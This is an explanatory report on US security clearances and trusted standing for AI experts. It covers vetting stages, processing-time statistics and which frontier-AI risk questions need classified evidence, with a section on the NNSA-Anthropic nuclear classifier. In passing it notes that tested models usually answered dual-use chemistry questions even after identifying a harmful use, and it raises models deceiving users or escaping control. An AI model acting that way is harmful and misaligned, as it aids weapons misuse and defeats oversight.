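# Security clearances and trusted standing for AI experts in national-security establishments

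## What is a security clearance, and what does it leave out?

A security clearance is a government's formal finding that a person may receive classified information up to a stated level. Governments use clearances to control who sees military plans, intelligence reports, weapons designs and other material whose release could harm national security. Clearances matter to the study of advanced AI because some of the evidence about the dangers of frontier models (the most capable AI systems at a given time) is classified, while many of the people who understand those models best work outside government. These experts need a clearance to see that evidence, but those who have one are often still denied access and may have no influence with the officials who can see it.

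### Levels and compartments

American officials grade classified information by how much harm its release could do. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets out three levels: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. It limits classification to information the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. The official who classifies something must be able to identify or describe the damage disclosure would cause. A clearance is named for the highest level it covers.

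Higher levels require deeper background checks. *Personnel Vetting Basics*, an undated US government fact sheet, matches each level to one of three tiers of investigation, which are gradually replacing an older set of five. The Energy Department's own clearances, L and Q, fit on the same scale. They cover work on nuclear weapons. Much of that work involves Restricted Data, which US law treats as classified from its creation.

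| Clearance | Harm that disclosure could cause | Tier of investigation | Energy Department clearance on that tier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidential | Damage to national security | Moderate | L |
| Secret | Serious damage | Moderate | L |
| Top Secret | Exceptionally grave damage | High | Q |

Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is classified intelligence that agencies hold in separate access systems, each needing approval beyond the basic clearance. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a guide for the US government by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, describes SCI as a designation that admits someone with a Top Secret clearance to particular compartments and subcompartments, although people often speak of it as a fourth level above Top Secret.

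Special access programmes apply the same idea to highly sensitive projects and policies. Most are classified Top Secret, though the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) cites Pentagon rules under which at least some may be Secret. Under the Obama administration's order, only the Attorney General, the Director of National Intelligence, the heads of the State, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, or their principal deputies can create such a programme, unless the President authorises otherwise. They can do so only if the law requires it, or if they find that the threat to the information is exceptional and the normal access rules are too weak. An agency head can restrict access even within the Information Security Oversight Office, the government's classification watchdog, to its director and one other employee, or to the director alone.

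Britain's nearest equivalents are Security Check, for regular access to SECRET material, and Developed Vetting, for frequent and unsupervised access to TOP SECRET. There too, an individual cannot apply without a sponsoring organisation.

### One applicant's path

Suppose a machine-learning engineer who is a US citizen applies to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. Her job would be to measure how much a new model helps someone plan a cyberattack.

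Before assessing her, officials rate the job by the damage that a person in it could do. Suppose they conclude that this one needs Top Secret access. CAISI makes her a conditional offer, and the department becomes her sponsor. A sponsor is the agency or approved contractor that must request a person's clearance. She then gives her fingerprints and fills in a long questionnaire about where she has lived and worked, her foreign travel and her close associates. *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026) adds that the government expects applicants to answer in their own words and not to rely on AI tools.

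The agency runs quick checks on her credit, identity, citizenship and any criminal record. Some agencies then grant an interim clearance, which gives provisional access while the full process continues.

Next, an investigator verifies her answers, searches records and may interview her and people who know her well. The investigator usually works for the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon. According to its *Personnel Vetting* web page, DCSA conducts 95 per cent of all federal background investigations, for more than 100 agencies.

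Investigators gather the facts, and an adjudicator decides by weighing the file against 13 published guidelines, which cover matters from allegiance and foreign influence to debt and drug use. Walsh and colleagues place the adjudicator inside the sponsoring agency, but in practice one agency, DCSA, also handles most of this work. Its fact sheet *Personnel Vetting* (2025) puts its share of national-security clearance decisions at 85 per cent. The Defense Department's large share of clearance holders probably explains much of that figure. A Pentagon official told the Senate in 2023 that more than 3.6 million of about 4.2 million holders worked for the department as soldiers, civilians or contractors.

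Agencies can add their own requirements. Most do not use a polygraph, but certain intelligence and law-enforcement agencies do for some positions, and they may also ask for a medical or psychological examination. Agencies also differ in the risks they will accept, so one can approve an applicant whom another rejects.

If the adjudicator finds the engineer eligible, the engineer still has to sign a non-disclosure agreement (Standard Form 312) and attend a security briefing before seeing any classified information. To enter an SCI compartment or a special access programme, she needs further approval and then a briefing specific to it. The whole process usually takes months.

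The government used to reinvestigate clearance holders every five to ten years. It now enrols them in continuous vetting, an automated system that checks databases for signs of trouble in seven categories, including foreign travel, suspicious financial activity and crime. The engineer must update her questionnaire every five years and report certain changes in her own life, as well as behaviour by others that might signal a risk. Under *Executive Order 12968* (1995), she also consents in writing to let investigators obtain her financial, credit and foreign-travel records if particular suspicions arise. That consent remains valid for three years after her access ends. If she moves to a job without classified work, her clearance may become inactive, but she remains eligible for a set period.

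### Why nobody can apply alone

The engineer could not have started any of this herself. The Congressional Research Service explains that people sometimes want a clearance in advance because they expect it to speed up hiring or help them win government contracts. But the government will not request or pay for an investigation until they have been offered a position that requires a clearance.

Under the 1995 order, agencies must keep the number of eligible people to the minimum their work requires, and may seek eligibility for someone only if there is a "demonstrated, foreseeable need for access". Under the Obama administration's order, agencies establish that need before the paperwork begins. Agencies also have a financial reason to limit requests, because the requesting agency normally pays. In 2023 DCSA charged other agencies $420 for the investigation behind a typical Secret clearance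 and $5,410 for the one behind a typical Top Secret clearance.

These limits have a good case behind them, because each additional cleared person might leak secrets or be recruited by a foreign service. But they work less well in a new field. A researcher cannot easily show that she needs material whose existence is secret, and an agency that has never worked with her has no contract or post on which to base a clearance request.

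The 1995 order defines "employee" broadly, to include an expert or consultant to an agency, a contractor, a grantee, and anyone else who acts on an agency's behalf and whom its head chooses to include. The order also allows eligibility for a temporary need, such as a single classified project, as long as the agency fixes an end date or event and the person meets the usual investigative standards. An independent AI researcher therefore does not need a government job to be eligible, but she does need an agency that wants her work enough to sponsor her.

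When experts work for a company, a university or a non-profit, the organisation generally also needs a facility clearance, which approves it to do classified work. DCSA's *FCL Orientation Handbook* (2018) lists two conditions: certain key managers must meet the requirements for personal clearances, and the organisation's employees must need information at the level requested. Like a person, an organisation cannot nominate itself; Jones, in *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a post on a recruitment site's blog, quotes the federal regulation that bars contractors from applying on their own behalf. Under DCSA's *Submitting a Sponsorship Request*, the request must come from a government contracting office or a prime contractor that already has a clearance, and DCSA then checks that the need arises from work on a classified contract. A non-profit that tests AI models with charitable money has no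 such contract, however relevant its tests are.

### Eligibility, access, need to know and trusted standing

Suppose the engineer has passed every stage and is now eligible for access up to Top Secret. Analysts at an intelligence agency have written a report on a foreign group that used a model like the one she works on to break into several power companies. She could learn from the report which attacks to test for. She never sees it, although nobody ever turns her down.

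Eligibility is an adjudicator's finding about a person, while access is the ability to read classified material. An agency may withhold access from an eligible person until it decides that her duties require it. *Personnel Vetting Basics* describes this as a common way to limit how many people can view classified data. The official October 2019 count of 4.2 million clearance holders includes people who had been found eligible but did not yet need to see anything classified.

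But suppose she does have access, and reads other Top Secret material every week. She can still see a classified item only if her work requires it, a rule called need to know. The 1995 order separates this decision about a specific piece of information from a general "need for access", which concerns a whole level of classification. The decision belongs to whoever already holds the information, in this case an analyst in another agency who may never have heard of her. The order makes the analyst responsible for checking her eligibility, confirming that she needs the report, and challenging any request that seems poorly founded. She is unlikely to request the report, because she does not know it exists. Even if a colleague has a copy, the agency that wrote it may have marked it so that nobody can pass it to another agency without permission.

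The Obama administration's order does require agency heads to set up procedures that make classified information available "to the maximum extent possible" to people who meet the criteria. Since need to know is one of those criteria, the provision does little to help the engineer. The order also lets agencies waive need to know for historical researchers and certain former senior officials, but it has no similar waiver for scientists studying a current danger.

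This rule is a sensible way to limit the damage a single spy can do, but it works badly when the person holding a secret cannot tell who would understand it. AI may produce many such cases, because an analyst who knows a foreign hacking group well may have no idea which features of a model made the group's attack possible.

Trusted standing is the confidence that leads officials to consult a person, share information with them and act on their advice. Officials give it informally, without an application or adjudication. Someone who loses a clearance can appeal, but there is no appeal when officials stop calling, and the person may not even notice for a while. Vetting also does not assess whether someone's technical judgement is reliable, which officials would want to know before acting on it. The 13 guidelines cover loyalty, honesty, discretion and vulnerability to pressure, but not whether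 the applicant understands neural networks or has been right about them before.

A person can also have trusted standing without a clearance. An official may trust an uncleared professor's judgement completely and ask her opinion on everything that is not secret. But her advice can draw only on public sources, and the official cannot tell her what she is missing. A clearance would have made it lawful for the engineer to read the report on the power companies, but it would not have prompted the analysts who wrote it to show it to her. If she had also had trusted standing with them, one of them might have thought of her and made the case that she needed to read it.

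### The experts concerned

The AI experts this report covers work in very different places. In *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), a study of how the US government could call on AI experts in a crisis, the legal research institute LawAI maps where they work, using interviews and public records. It concludes that the great majority of American expertise in AI security lies outside government.

The government groups that work on AI and security are small. CAISI had slightly more than 20 staff when LawAI wrote. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funds work on the robustness of military AI, and the National Security Agency has an AI Security Center whose size is not public. The Energy Department's national laboratories employ researchers on AI and on nuclear, chemical and biological threats, and one of LawAI's interviewees thought the laboratories had more expertise than people generally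 realise.

Federally funded research and development centres, such as MITRE and those that RAND runs, are the outside groups closest to government. They already have cleared staff and working ties with agencies, so their people are easier to call on in an emergency. Frontier developers such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have the highest concentration of talent, with hundreds of researchers working on alignment, safety and security. Their staff know the newest models first-hand but also hold shares and options in the companies they would be advising on.

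Universities, non-profit research groups and independent researchers make up the rest. Academics bring deep theoretical knowledge, though many are not US citizens and some struggle to turn theory into advice that an agency can use in a crisis. Independent researchers and staff at non-profits such as Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, are fewer but bring specialised skills and a public-interest motive. Some of them have unconventional careers that fit poorly with government hiring.

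Here, an outside safety researcher is someone who studies risks from advanced AI and works for neither a government nor a frontier developer. They range from a RAND analyst with a Top Secret clearance to a self-funded researcher who has never met an intelligence official. Nobody can say how many of them hold clearances. LawAI's interviews indicated that even the government has no comprehensive database of cleared AI security professionals, and that agencies often know little about one another's technical staff.

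## How long does a clearance take?

In mid-2026, employees of US defence contractors waited an average of about eight months for a first Top Secret clearance and six and a half months for a first Secret one. The published averages for the government as a whole are shorter, about five months for Top Secret and just under three for Secret. Officials have also published a Top Secret average of under two months for the background investigation alone. These figures cover different applicants and different parts of the process, and most leave out the slowest cases. An outside safety researcher would often come in through a contractor, so the eight-month figure is usually the one to plan on.

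### The latest figures

For contractors, a first Top Secret clearance took 243 days on average: 20 to open the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to adjudicate. A first Secret clearance took 197 days: 21 to open the case, 59 to investigate and 117 to adjudicate. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site that reports on vetting, published these figures in September 2026, after a DCSA official presented them to an industry advisory committee.

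The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for April to June 2026 gives the government-wide figures. The council is a group of senior officials who answer to the President for how agencies vet their staff. The council's targets for the end of its current reforms are 75 days for a Top Secret case and 40 days for a Secret one.

| What the average covers | Cases counted | Top Secret (days) | Secret (days) |
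| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contractors, whole process, reported September 2026 | All | 243 | 197 |
| Contractors, whole process, October to December 2025 | Fastest 90% | 227 | 156 |
| Whole government, whole process, October to December 2025 | Fastest 90% | 205 | 92 |
| Whole government, whole process, January to March 2026 | Fastest 90% | 148 | 85 |
| DCSA investigations only, April to June 2026 | All | 82 | 57 |
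| DCSA investigations only, April to June 2026 | Fastest 90% | 67 | 49 |
| Council's goal, whole process | | 75 | 40 |

The government-wide averages for January to March 2026 deserve some caution. Jones, in *DCSA Processing Times*, found the same two numbers, 148 and 85, in the council's previous report, where they were projections. The council may have forecast both correctly to the day, or it may have repeated the projections instead of reporting measured times. A fall of 57 days in one quarter would also be surprising, because the council later reported that Top Secret investigations sped up by only 18 days over the same period.

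That leaves October to December 2025 as the last quarter with firm figures. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gives contractor averages for that quarter, which can be fairly compared with the government-wide averages because both cover only the fastest 90 per cent of cases. Contractors waited 22 days longer than the government-wide average for Top Secret and 64 days longer for Secret. But Jones noticed that the council first published the government-wide Secret figure as 104 days and later changed it to 92 without comment.

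ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) attributes the gap to the very large number of military recruits in the government-wide data. Recruits are mostly young, with short work histories and few foreign contacts, so their files are presumably quick to check. A mid-career AI researcher who has worked in three countries has little in common with them. The engineer who applied to CAISI would be a civilian employee. The council publishes no separate headline average for civilians, although Jones notes that the law requires it to separate government staff from contractors as far as practicable.

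### Where each clock starts and stops

The Performance Accountability Council measures end-to-end time from when an agency begins to collect information from the applicant until an official records the adjudicator's decision in a government database. The definition appears in the council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*, slides that accompany the main report.

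The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees clearances and collects these data, has used a later starting point. It counted from the day the applicant submitted the form, which left out the time spent filling it in and correcting it, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Officials at five agencies told GAO that applicants usually needed 3 to 10 days to fill in the form and another 2 to 5 for any corrections, so the official average could leave out up to 15 days. ODNI planned to include this time from the 2026 fiscal year, but Jones could find no confirmation that the published 2026 averages include it.

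Mistakes in a submission can delay a clearance. When an investigating agency rejects a submission, usually over missing fingerprints, an incomplete package or a request for the wrong level of investigation, the sponsor takes 12.5 days on average to fix the problem. This happened to 2.9 per cent of cases between April and June 2026.

Published processing times don't include the time a researcher spends finding a sponsor, which could easily be the longest wait for someone outside government. They also stop when she becomes eligible, so they leave out any further wait before she first reads a classified document.

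Many people start work before the process ends. In a preliminary determination, an agency reviews the person's form, fingerprints and a few quick checks, then decides whether they can start while the investigation continues. Between April and June 2026, this took an average of 24 days for Top Secret posts and 11 days for Secret posts. The council estimates that about 80 per cent of people in vetting can start this way. However, only about half of agencies supplied data for the previous quarter, and the figures include posts with no classified work. A preliminary determination also differs from the interim clearance that a contractor's employee needs to handle secrets early. Jones found no published average for interim clearances.

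### The slowest tenth of cases

In its report for January to March 2026, the Performance Accountability Council said DCSA was completing Top Secret investigations in an average of 57 days and Secret ones in 44, close to the fastest pace since 2012. These averages cover only the "fastest 90 per cent" of finished cases, a method that goes back to a 2004 law.

Suppose an agency finishes ten investigations, nine in 60 days each and one in 600. The fastest-90-per-cent method gives an average of 60 days because it excludes the long case, and it would give the same figure if that case had taken three years. The average of all ten is 114 days.

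Leaving out the slowest 10 per cent of cases makes it easier to tell whether ordinary cases are speeding up, because a few cases stall for reasons that no agency controls, such as an applicant who is posted abroad or a foreign government that will not answer questions. But an agency that reports only the fastest 90 per cent has little incentive to finish the hardest cases, and applicants cannot know in advance which group they will be in.

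In its next report, the council began to include all cases and published both figures for the same quarter. Top Secret investigations averaged 67 days by the old method and 82 by the new one. These figures imply that the slowest tenth of cases, which the old method left out, averaged about 217 days. For Secret investigations, the same calculation gives about 130 days for the slowest tenth, against 49 for the rest.

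The new report also showed a smaller improvement than the 57-day figure had suggested. Using the same fastest-90-per-cent method, the council now put Top Secret investigations in January to March 2026 at 90 days, or 108 days when all cases were counted. It had originally written that investigations reached 57 days "by the end of the quarter", so that figure may have covered only the last few weeks. But its table placed the 57 beside full-quarter averages for earlier periods, which made the improvement look much steeper than it was. The revised figures still show a large, steady fall over four quarters, from 157 days to 108, 90 and then 67.

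The contractors' average for a Top Secret clearance was 227 days under the old method and 243 under the new one. ClearanceJobs, which published the figures, notes that they can't be compared directly because the method changed. The actual wait may have grown, shrunk or stayed the same.

### The GAO review

GAO found in a December 2025 review for the House Armed Services Committee that DCSA had miscalculated clearance times for five years because it did not correctly exclude the slowest tenth of cases.

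GAO selected seven agencies of different kinds and examined ODNI's data on them for April to June 2024. Where it could, it obtained records of individual cases, recalculated the averages and compared its results with the official ones. It found that 36 of 42 figures (86 per cent) on how long clearances took were inaccurate, and a third of the 42 were off by 20 per cent or more. The seven agencies report on more than 90 per cent of clearance holders, but GAO warns that its sample does not represent every agency, so the 86 per cent is not an error rate for the whole government. It also could not check whether the case records themselves were accurate.

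Thirty of the 36 errors came from one mistake. ODNI had told agencies to drop the slowest tenth of cases once, by total length, and use the remaining cases for every average. DCSA dropped the slowest tenth again for each stage, so it removed a different set of cases each time. An invented set of ten cases shows the effect.

| Case | Initiation | Investigation | Adjudication | Total days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
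| Seven ordinary cases, each | 10 | 60 | 20 | 90 |
| One with a slow start | 100 | 60 | 20 | 180 |
| One with a slow adjudication | 10 | 60 | 200 | 270 |
| One with a slow investigation | 10 | 500 | 20 | 530 |
| Average by ODNI's method | 20 | 60 | 40 | 120 |
| Average by DCSA's method | 10 | 60 | 20 | 120 |

ODNI's method removes only the 530-day case. It keeps the late start and the slow adjudication, and the three stages add up to the total. DCSA's method removes every delay from the stage in which it happened, so the stages add up to 90 days although the whole process took 120. In the real data, this mistake lowered the reported average time for the General Services Administration to open a case from 36 days to 28. It also led ODNI to credit the Defense Department with meeting a goal for contractors that the department had missed.

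The mistake affected the figures for 95 per cent of clearances across the government. DCSA agreed with the finding and told GAO that it had used the wrong method from the 2020 fiscal year until the start of the 2025 fiscal year, in October 2024, when it corrected the error. The 2026 averages are therefore free of this error, but anyone comparing them with the stage-by-stage figures for 2020 to 2024 will underestimate how slow those years were.

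ODNI neither accepted nor rejected GAO's four recommendations. It objected that GAO's standards for reliable data were meant for auditors, that it lacked the staff and systems to audit agencies, and that it had no real power to make them comply. GAO replied that the Director of National Intelligence has a duty to oversee the process, but it softened one recommendation to require ODNI only to monitor whether agencies followed its guidance, not to ensure that they did. In its next report, the Performance Accountability Council accepted that the gaps undermined the data's credibility and promised that ODNI would address them. Seven months later, GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) still listed personnel vetting among the matters needing ODNI's urgent attention.

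The council's main report shows 121,000 unfinished investigations at DCSA for April to June 2026, but the accompanying slides show more than 152,000.

### How the backlog grew and shrank

In the 2004 intelligence reform law, Congress asked agencies to plan for decisions on most clearances within 60 days. Jones explains that this applied only "to the extent practical" and never bound agencies in any individual case, though people often remember it as a legal deadline. Congress repealed the provision in December 2023, and the law that replaced it sets no number of days.

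Agencies missed the 60-day target by a wide margin over the following decade. At worst, the average Top Secret investigation took 411 days and the average Secret one 173, according to the ClearanceJobs Blog's *Background Investigations*. GAO added the clearance process to its list of high-risk government programmes in January 2018. Two months later the council launched Trusted Workforce 2.0, a long reform programme whose first task was to reduce the backlog of investigations. The following year President Trump moved most investigations from the government's personnel office, which had suffered a huge data breach in 2015, to the new DCSA.

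Waiting times then fell quickly. By about early 2020 DCSA had cut Top Secret investigations to 79 days and was meeting its goal for the first time since June 2014. ExecutiveGov reported that the whole process for a Top Secret clearance took 135 days in the third quarter of 2020, down from 305 in 2019.

The improvement did not last, and GAO found that waits for a first Top Secret clearance lengthened steadily from fiscal year 2022 to 2025. DCSA's unfinished investigations reached 259,000 in the summer of 2024. The cause is hard to determine, but late software probably contributed. DCSA was supposed to have a new computer system for vetting by 2019. Legis1's *Pentagon's $4.6 Billion Background Check System Still Broken, Congress Told* reports that DCSA paused the project in early 2024 after missing several milestones, and that its total cost is now projected at $4.6 billion.

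The size of the backlog determines how long new applicants wait. DCSA handled about 541,000 initial investigations at the Secret and Top Secret levels in the year to March 2026, or nearly 1,500 a day. At that pace, a backlog of 259,000 cases amounts to about 175 days of work. By early 2026 the backlog had fallen to 101,000 cases, or about 68 days.

The council credits the fall to reforms at DCSA that began in early 2025, but says little about what they were. It also pressed agencies to stop requesting the old periodic reinvestigations, and requests fell from 7,716 in the first quarter of 2025 to 73 in the second quarter of 2026. That saved some effort, but the drop is too small to explain why more than 150,000 cases disappeared.

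The average Top Secret wait at first rose even as the backlog shrank, reaching 220 days in the summer of 2025, a year after the backlog had peaked. The official averages count only finished cases, so they stay low while old cases pile up and rise when investigators finally close them. This makes them a poor early warning of delays, and the council treats the number of open cases as a better guide to future waits.

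That number is rising again. The council attributes the rise to alerts from continuous vetting, which investigators have to follow up, and to more new applicants from the armed forces and several other agencies. The backlog of alert cases grew from 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June 2026. Investigations were still getting faster in that quarter, but the council warns that they may slow down in the coming ones.

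### Why the delay has moved to adjudication

In the summer of 2025, a Top Secret clearance took 220 days across the government, with 12 days to open the case, 168 to investigate and 40 to adjudicate. A year later, a contractor's clearance took 243 days, including 97 for investigation and 126 for adjudication.

Some of this change comes from the new way of counting. The contractor figures include every case, and difficult files probably wait longest at adjudication. But adjudication for contractors was already slowing in late 2025, when both DCSA and ClearanceJobs still used the old method.

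The most likely explanation is that the backlog moved from investigators to adjudicators. Each investigation that DCSA finishes goes to an adjudicator. As investigators worked through their backlog, they sent adjudicators well over 100,000 files on top of the normal flow. Those files have to wait unless agencies hire adjudicators just as quickly.

Adjudicators also have to judge the more serious alerts from continuous vetting. The council estimates that the system produces 1.13 new actionable alerts each quarter for every hundred people enrolled. At that rate, DCSA's contractor enrolments, about 984,000 in all, would generate around 11,000 such alerts a quarter.

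Agencies have automated the easiest decisions. The eVetting system approves files with no problems or only minor ones, and in 2025 it made more than 102,000 favourable decisions for 34 agencies. The council says the system saved a total of 4.2 million days, which is about 41 days per case. But the rules the council describes cover Secret-level cases and certain positions of public trust, so a Top Secret applicant with a complicated life abroad still needs a human adjudicator.

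Faster adjudication would shorten the wait for contractors more than faster investigation. The council's goals for a Top Secret case allow 45 days for investigation and 15 for adjudication. If DCSA met only the adjudication goal, the average contractor wait would fall from 243 days to 132, compared with 191 if it met only the investigation goal.

### SCI, polygraphs, foreign ties and transfers

The figures above are for an ordinary clearance. Much of the classified evidence about AI is likely to be SCI, and agencies take additional time to approve access to SCI or to special access programmes. Jones found no published figure for how much.

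It is just as unclear how long vetting takes when it includes a polygraph. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust*, a former senior CIA official recalls that his vetting, including a polygraph, took about six months. He joined the intelligence community about three decades ago and thinks the process can take considerably longer now. One person's memory is weak evidence, but the official data on intelligence agencies are not much better. In November 2023 the intelligence community's inspector general examined seven of its organisations and found that several did not accurately record or report how long their clearances took, and that they did not all calculate the time in the same way.

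Foreign ties affect AI researchers more than most applicants, because so many trained abroad or write papers with colleagues in other countries. These ties give investigators more people to trace and adjudicators more to weigh. Neither the council nor DCSA publishes waiting times by type of problem, but these applicants probably make up a disproportionate share of the slowest tenth of cases, where a Top Secret investigation alone averages about seven months. For a researcher with a spouse or parents in China, the whole process probably takes well over a year, though that is a guess.

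Moving an existing clearance can be much quicker. Agencies are generally supposed to accept each other's decisions, a practice called reciprocity. Within the Defense Department, the average transfer took 40 days in mid-2019. From the spring of 2022 until early 2026 it took one day, according to the Performance Accountability Council, and it has since risen, but to no more than two days. So the fastest option by far for an agency that urgently needs an AI expert is to find one who already holds a clearance.

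Outside the Defense Department, nobody knows how long transfers take. The council plans to cover other agencies once the new computer system can collect the data. When GAO reviewed reciprocity in January 2024, ODNI could not supply reliable figures on how often agencies accepted one another's clearances. FedScoop reported that two of the five agencies in that review had not told ODNI how often they found people ineligible for a transfer. The Treasury submitted no reciprocity data for the quarter GAO studied in a later review, although its officials said transfers had taken place. An expert who moves from an Energy Department laboratory to an intelligence agency could wait a day or several months, and no public figures show which is typical.

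Even a transfer inside the Defense Department can stall if continuous vetting has raised an alert about the person. The alert can block a move to a new contract or a special access programme until an official resolves it. Contractors complained to DCSA about this in 2026 and asked how long such alerts usually take to clear. DCSA promised to work on better figures.

An organisation that needs a facility clearance has a separate wait. In its 2026 plan, DCSA aims to complete the vetting for 90 per cent of these cases within 14 days of receiving the paperwork, and the rest within 30. If it finds a risk that needs fixing, such as foreign ownership, it allows an average of 45 days to put safeguards in place. These targets apply only once DCSA has a complete package, so a small non-profit that has never done classified work would also need time to win a sponsor and prepare one.

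## Which questions about frontier AI need classified information?

Most questions about how a frontier model behaves need no classified information. Researchers can study the model and the records of what it did, which normally belong to a company, to learn whether it deceives its users or breaks out of a test environment. Classified information matters when the answer depends on how a weapon works or what a foreign government is doing. A wait of eight months or more for a clearance is therefore a serious obstacle to research on those questions, but it doesn't affect most research on model behavior.

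| Question | What public evidence can show | What classified information adds | Can an uncleared researcher answer it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Could a model help someone build a nuclear weapon? | Whether it refuses, and how much open physics it knows | The correct answers about weapon design | No |
| Could it help with a biological or chemical weapon? | Its grasp of published science | Who is trying, and where they get stuck | Largely |
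| Could it strengthen a state's cyber operations? | Its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | Real targets, defences and attack tools | Partly |
| Could a foreign state steal a model? | Weak points in a developer's security | Which states are trying, and by what methods | Partly |
| How advanced are foreign AI programmes? | Released models and papers | Unreleased systems, military uses and plans | Partly |
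| Does a model deceive people or escape control? | Tests, and the developer's own records | Little, unless it happens on a secret network | Yes, if the developer cooperates |

The Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) divided government testing along similar lines. The AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, was to lead unclassified tests for cyber, biological, chemical and autonomy risks. The National Security Agency (NSA) was to run classified cyber tests, and the Energy Department was to handle all tests for nuclear risks. In June 2026, President Trump replaced that memorandum with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which does not divide testing this way.

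### Nuclear weapons

Suppose a tester without a clearance asks a model for the size of a component in a nuclear warhead, and the model gives a number. The number would be dangerous if correct, but otherwise it might be harmless or even mislead a bomb-maker. To check it, she has to compare it with the true figure, which is Restricted Data. A cleared colleague cannot tell her whether the model was right, because that would confirm the secret.

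She can still record how often the model refuses and test it on the nuclear physics in textbooks. But she can't tell from either result whether the answers it does give matter, because she can't distinguish convincing nonsense from something real that the model has worked out.

The model's answer may itself count as Restricted Data. Apparently for this reason, the Biden administration asked the Energy Department, in the White House memorandum, to say after each round of tests whether anyone needed to act to prevent the unauthorised disclosure of Restricted Data.

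Testing therefore has to happen where people already know the answers. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a Top Secret environment.

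### The nuclear classifier

After a year of these tests, NNSA and Anthropic began building a classifier together as a safeguard. The classifier, an AI system that sorts text into categories, would distinguish attempts to learn about weapons from ordinary conversations about reactors, nuclear medicine or arms policy. NNSA drew up a list of warning signs, informed by what its testers had seen, at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it. Anthropic's engineers then used the list to build the classifier.

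Testing the classifier was awkward because NNSA could not reveal its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they used artificial prompts. Anthropic took examples from NNSA, generated many more like them, some harmful and some harmless, and ran them all through the classifier. NNSA then checked whether the classifier's scores matched the expected labels, and Anthropic refined the system and repeated the cycle. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts.

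The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. Since all its errors were missed harmful prompts, about 73 per cent of the test set must have been harmful. That leaves perhaps 80 harmless prompts, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 3 or 4 per cent. In real use almost every conversation is harmless, so even a much lower rate could produce more false alarms than genuine cases.

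When Anthropic tried the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic, it wrongly flagged conversations about news from the Middle East. A second system, which reviews flagged conversations together, labelled them harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. These results are encouraging, but Anthropic gave no detection rate for real traffic.

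The project is a good model for other secret subjects because a few cleared people turned what they knew into a tool that others could use without a clearance. But those users have to trust that NNSA's list is complete. If NNSA left out a route to a weapon because even naming it would reveal too much, the classifier might miss that route. The test would probably miss it too, because its prompts were based on NNSA's examples.

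### Biological and chemical weapons

Restricted Data covers only nuclear weapons and materials. Much of the science behind biological and chemical weapons is published in ordinary journals, so an uncleared specialist can usually tell whether a model's answer about these weapons is correct.

Researchers can therefore learn quite a lot from public tests. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, worked with CAISI on a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions that have both harmless and harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50 per cent accurate, with the best at about 67 per cent. The models usually answered questions even when they identified a possible harmful use.

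Developers base important decisions on this kind of evidence. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it also adopted stricter safeguards against weapons misuse. It cited the model's results on proxy tasks, which stand in for the dangerous work itself, and reports from outside testers who found the model qualitatively different from any they had tried before.

Intelligence can show whether anyone is trying to use a model's help to make a weapon, and what is holding them back. Suppose a model scores highly on advice about one stage of making a weapon, but secret reports show that every group that tried failed at a later stage. The high score would then matter less than it seems, and a modest score on the later stage would matter more. The Biden administration gave the Department of Homeland Security the job of supplying threat information and putting test results in context.

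It was more cautious about classified biological and chemical tests than about nuclear and cyber ones, and asked only for a roadmap and a pilot project. One concern was that outsiders might mistake the tests for weapons development. This is reasonable, because a secret government project on how to make a biological weapon looks much the same whatever its purpose. The public text of NSPM-11 does not mention biological or chemical weapons, but the White House also ordered a classified annex.

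### Cyber operations, stolen models and foreign programmes

Public tests can measure a model's skill at cyberattacks, but not how useful that skill would be against a particular network. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), assessed a Chinese model in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used a benchmark that gives a model a software vulnerability and measures whether it can build a complete working attack.

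Questions about how a model performs against real defences and targets need classified information. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) cites reporting by The New York Times that NSA has been experimenting with versions of Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. NSA is using it to test the defences of American military networks, and is evaluating how well it finds weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The results would be a better measure of the model's military value than any public benchmark, so NSA is unlikely to publish them.

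Theft raises a similar difficulty. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. An outside security tester can find a hole in a developer's defences, but deciding how strong those defences should be requires some idea of who is trying to break in. The White House memorandum of 2024 stated publicly that foreign states "almost certainly aim to obtain and repurpose the fruits of AI innovation". It gave no evidence, so readers without a clearance have to take the claim on trust.

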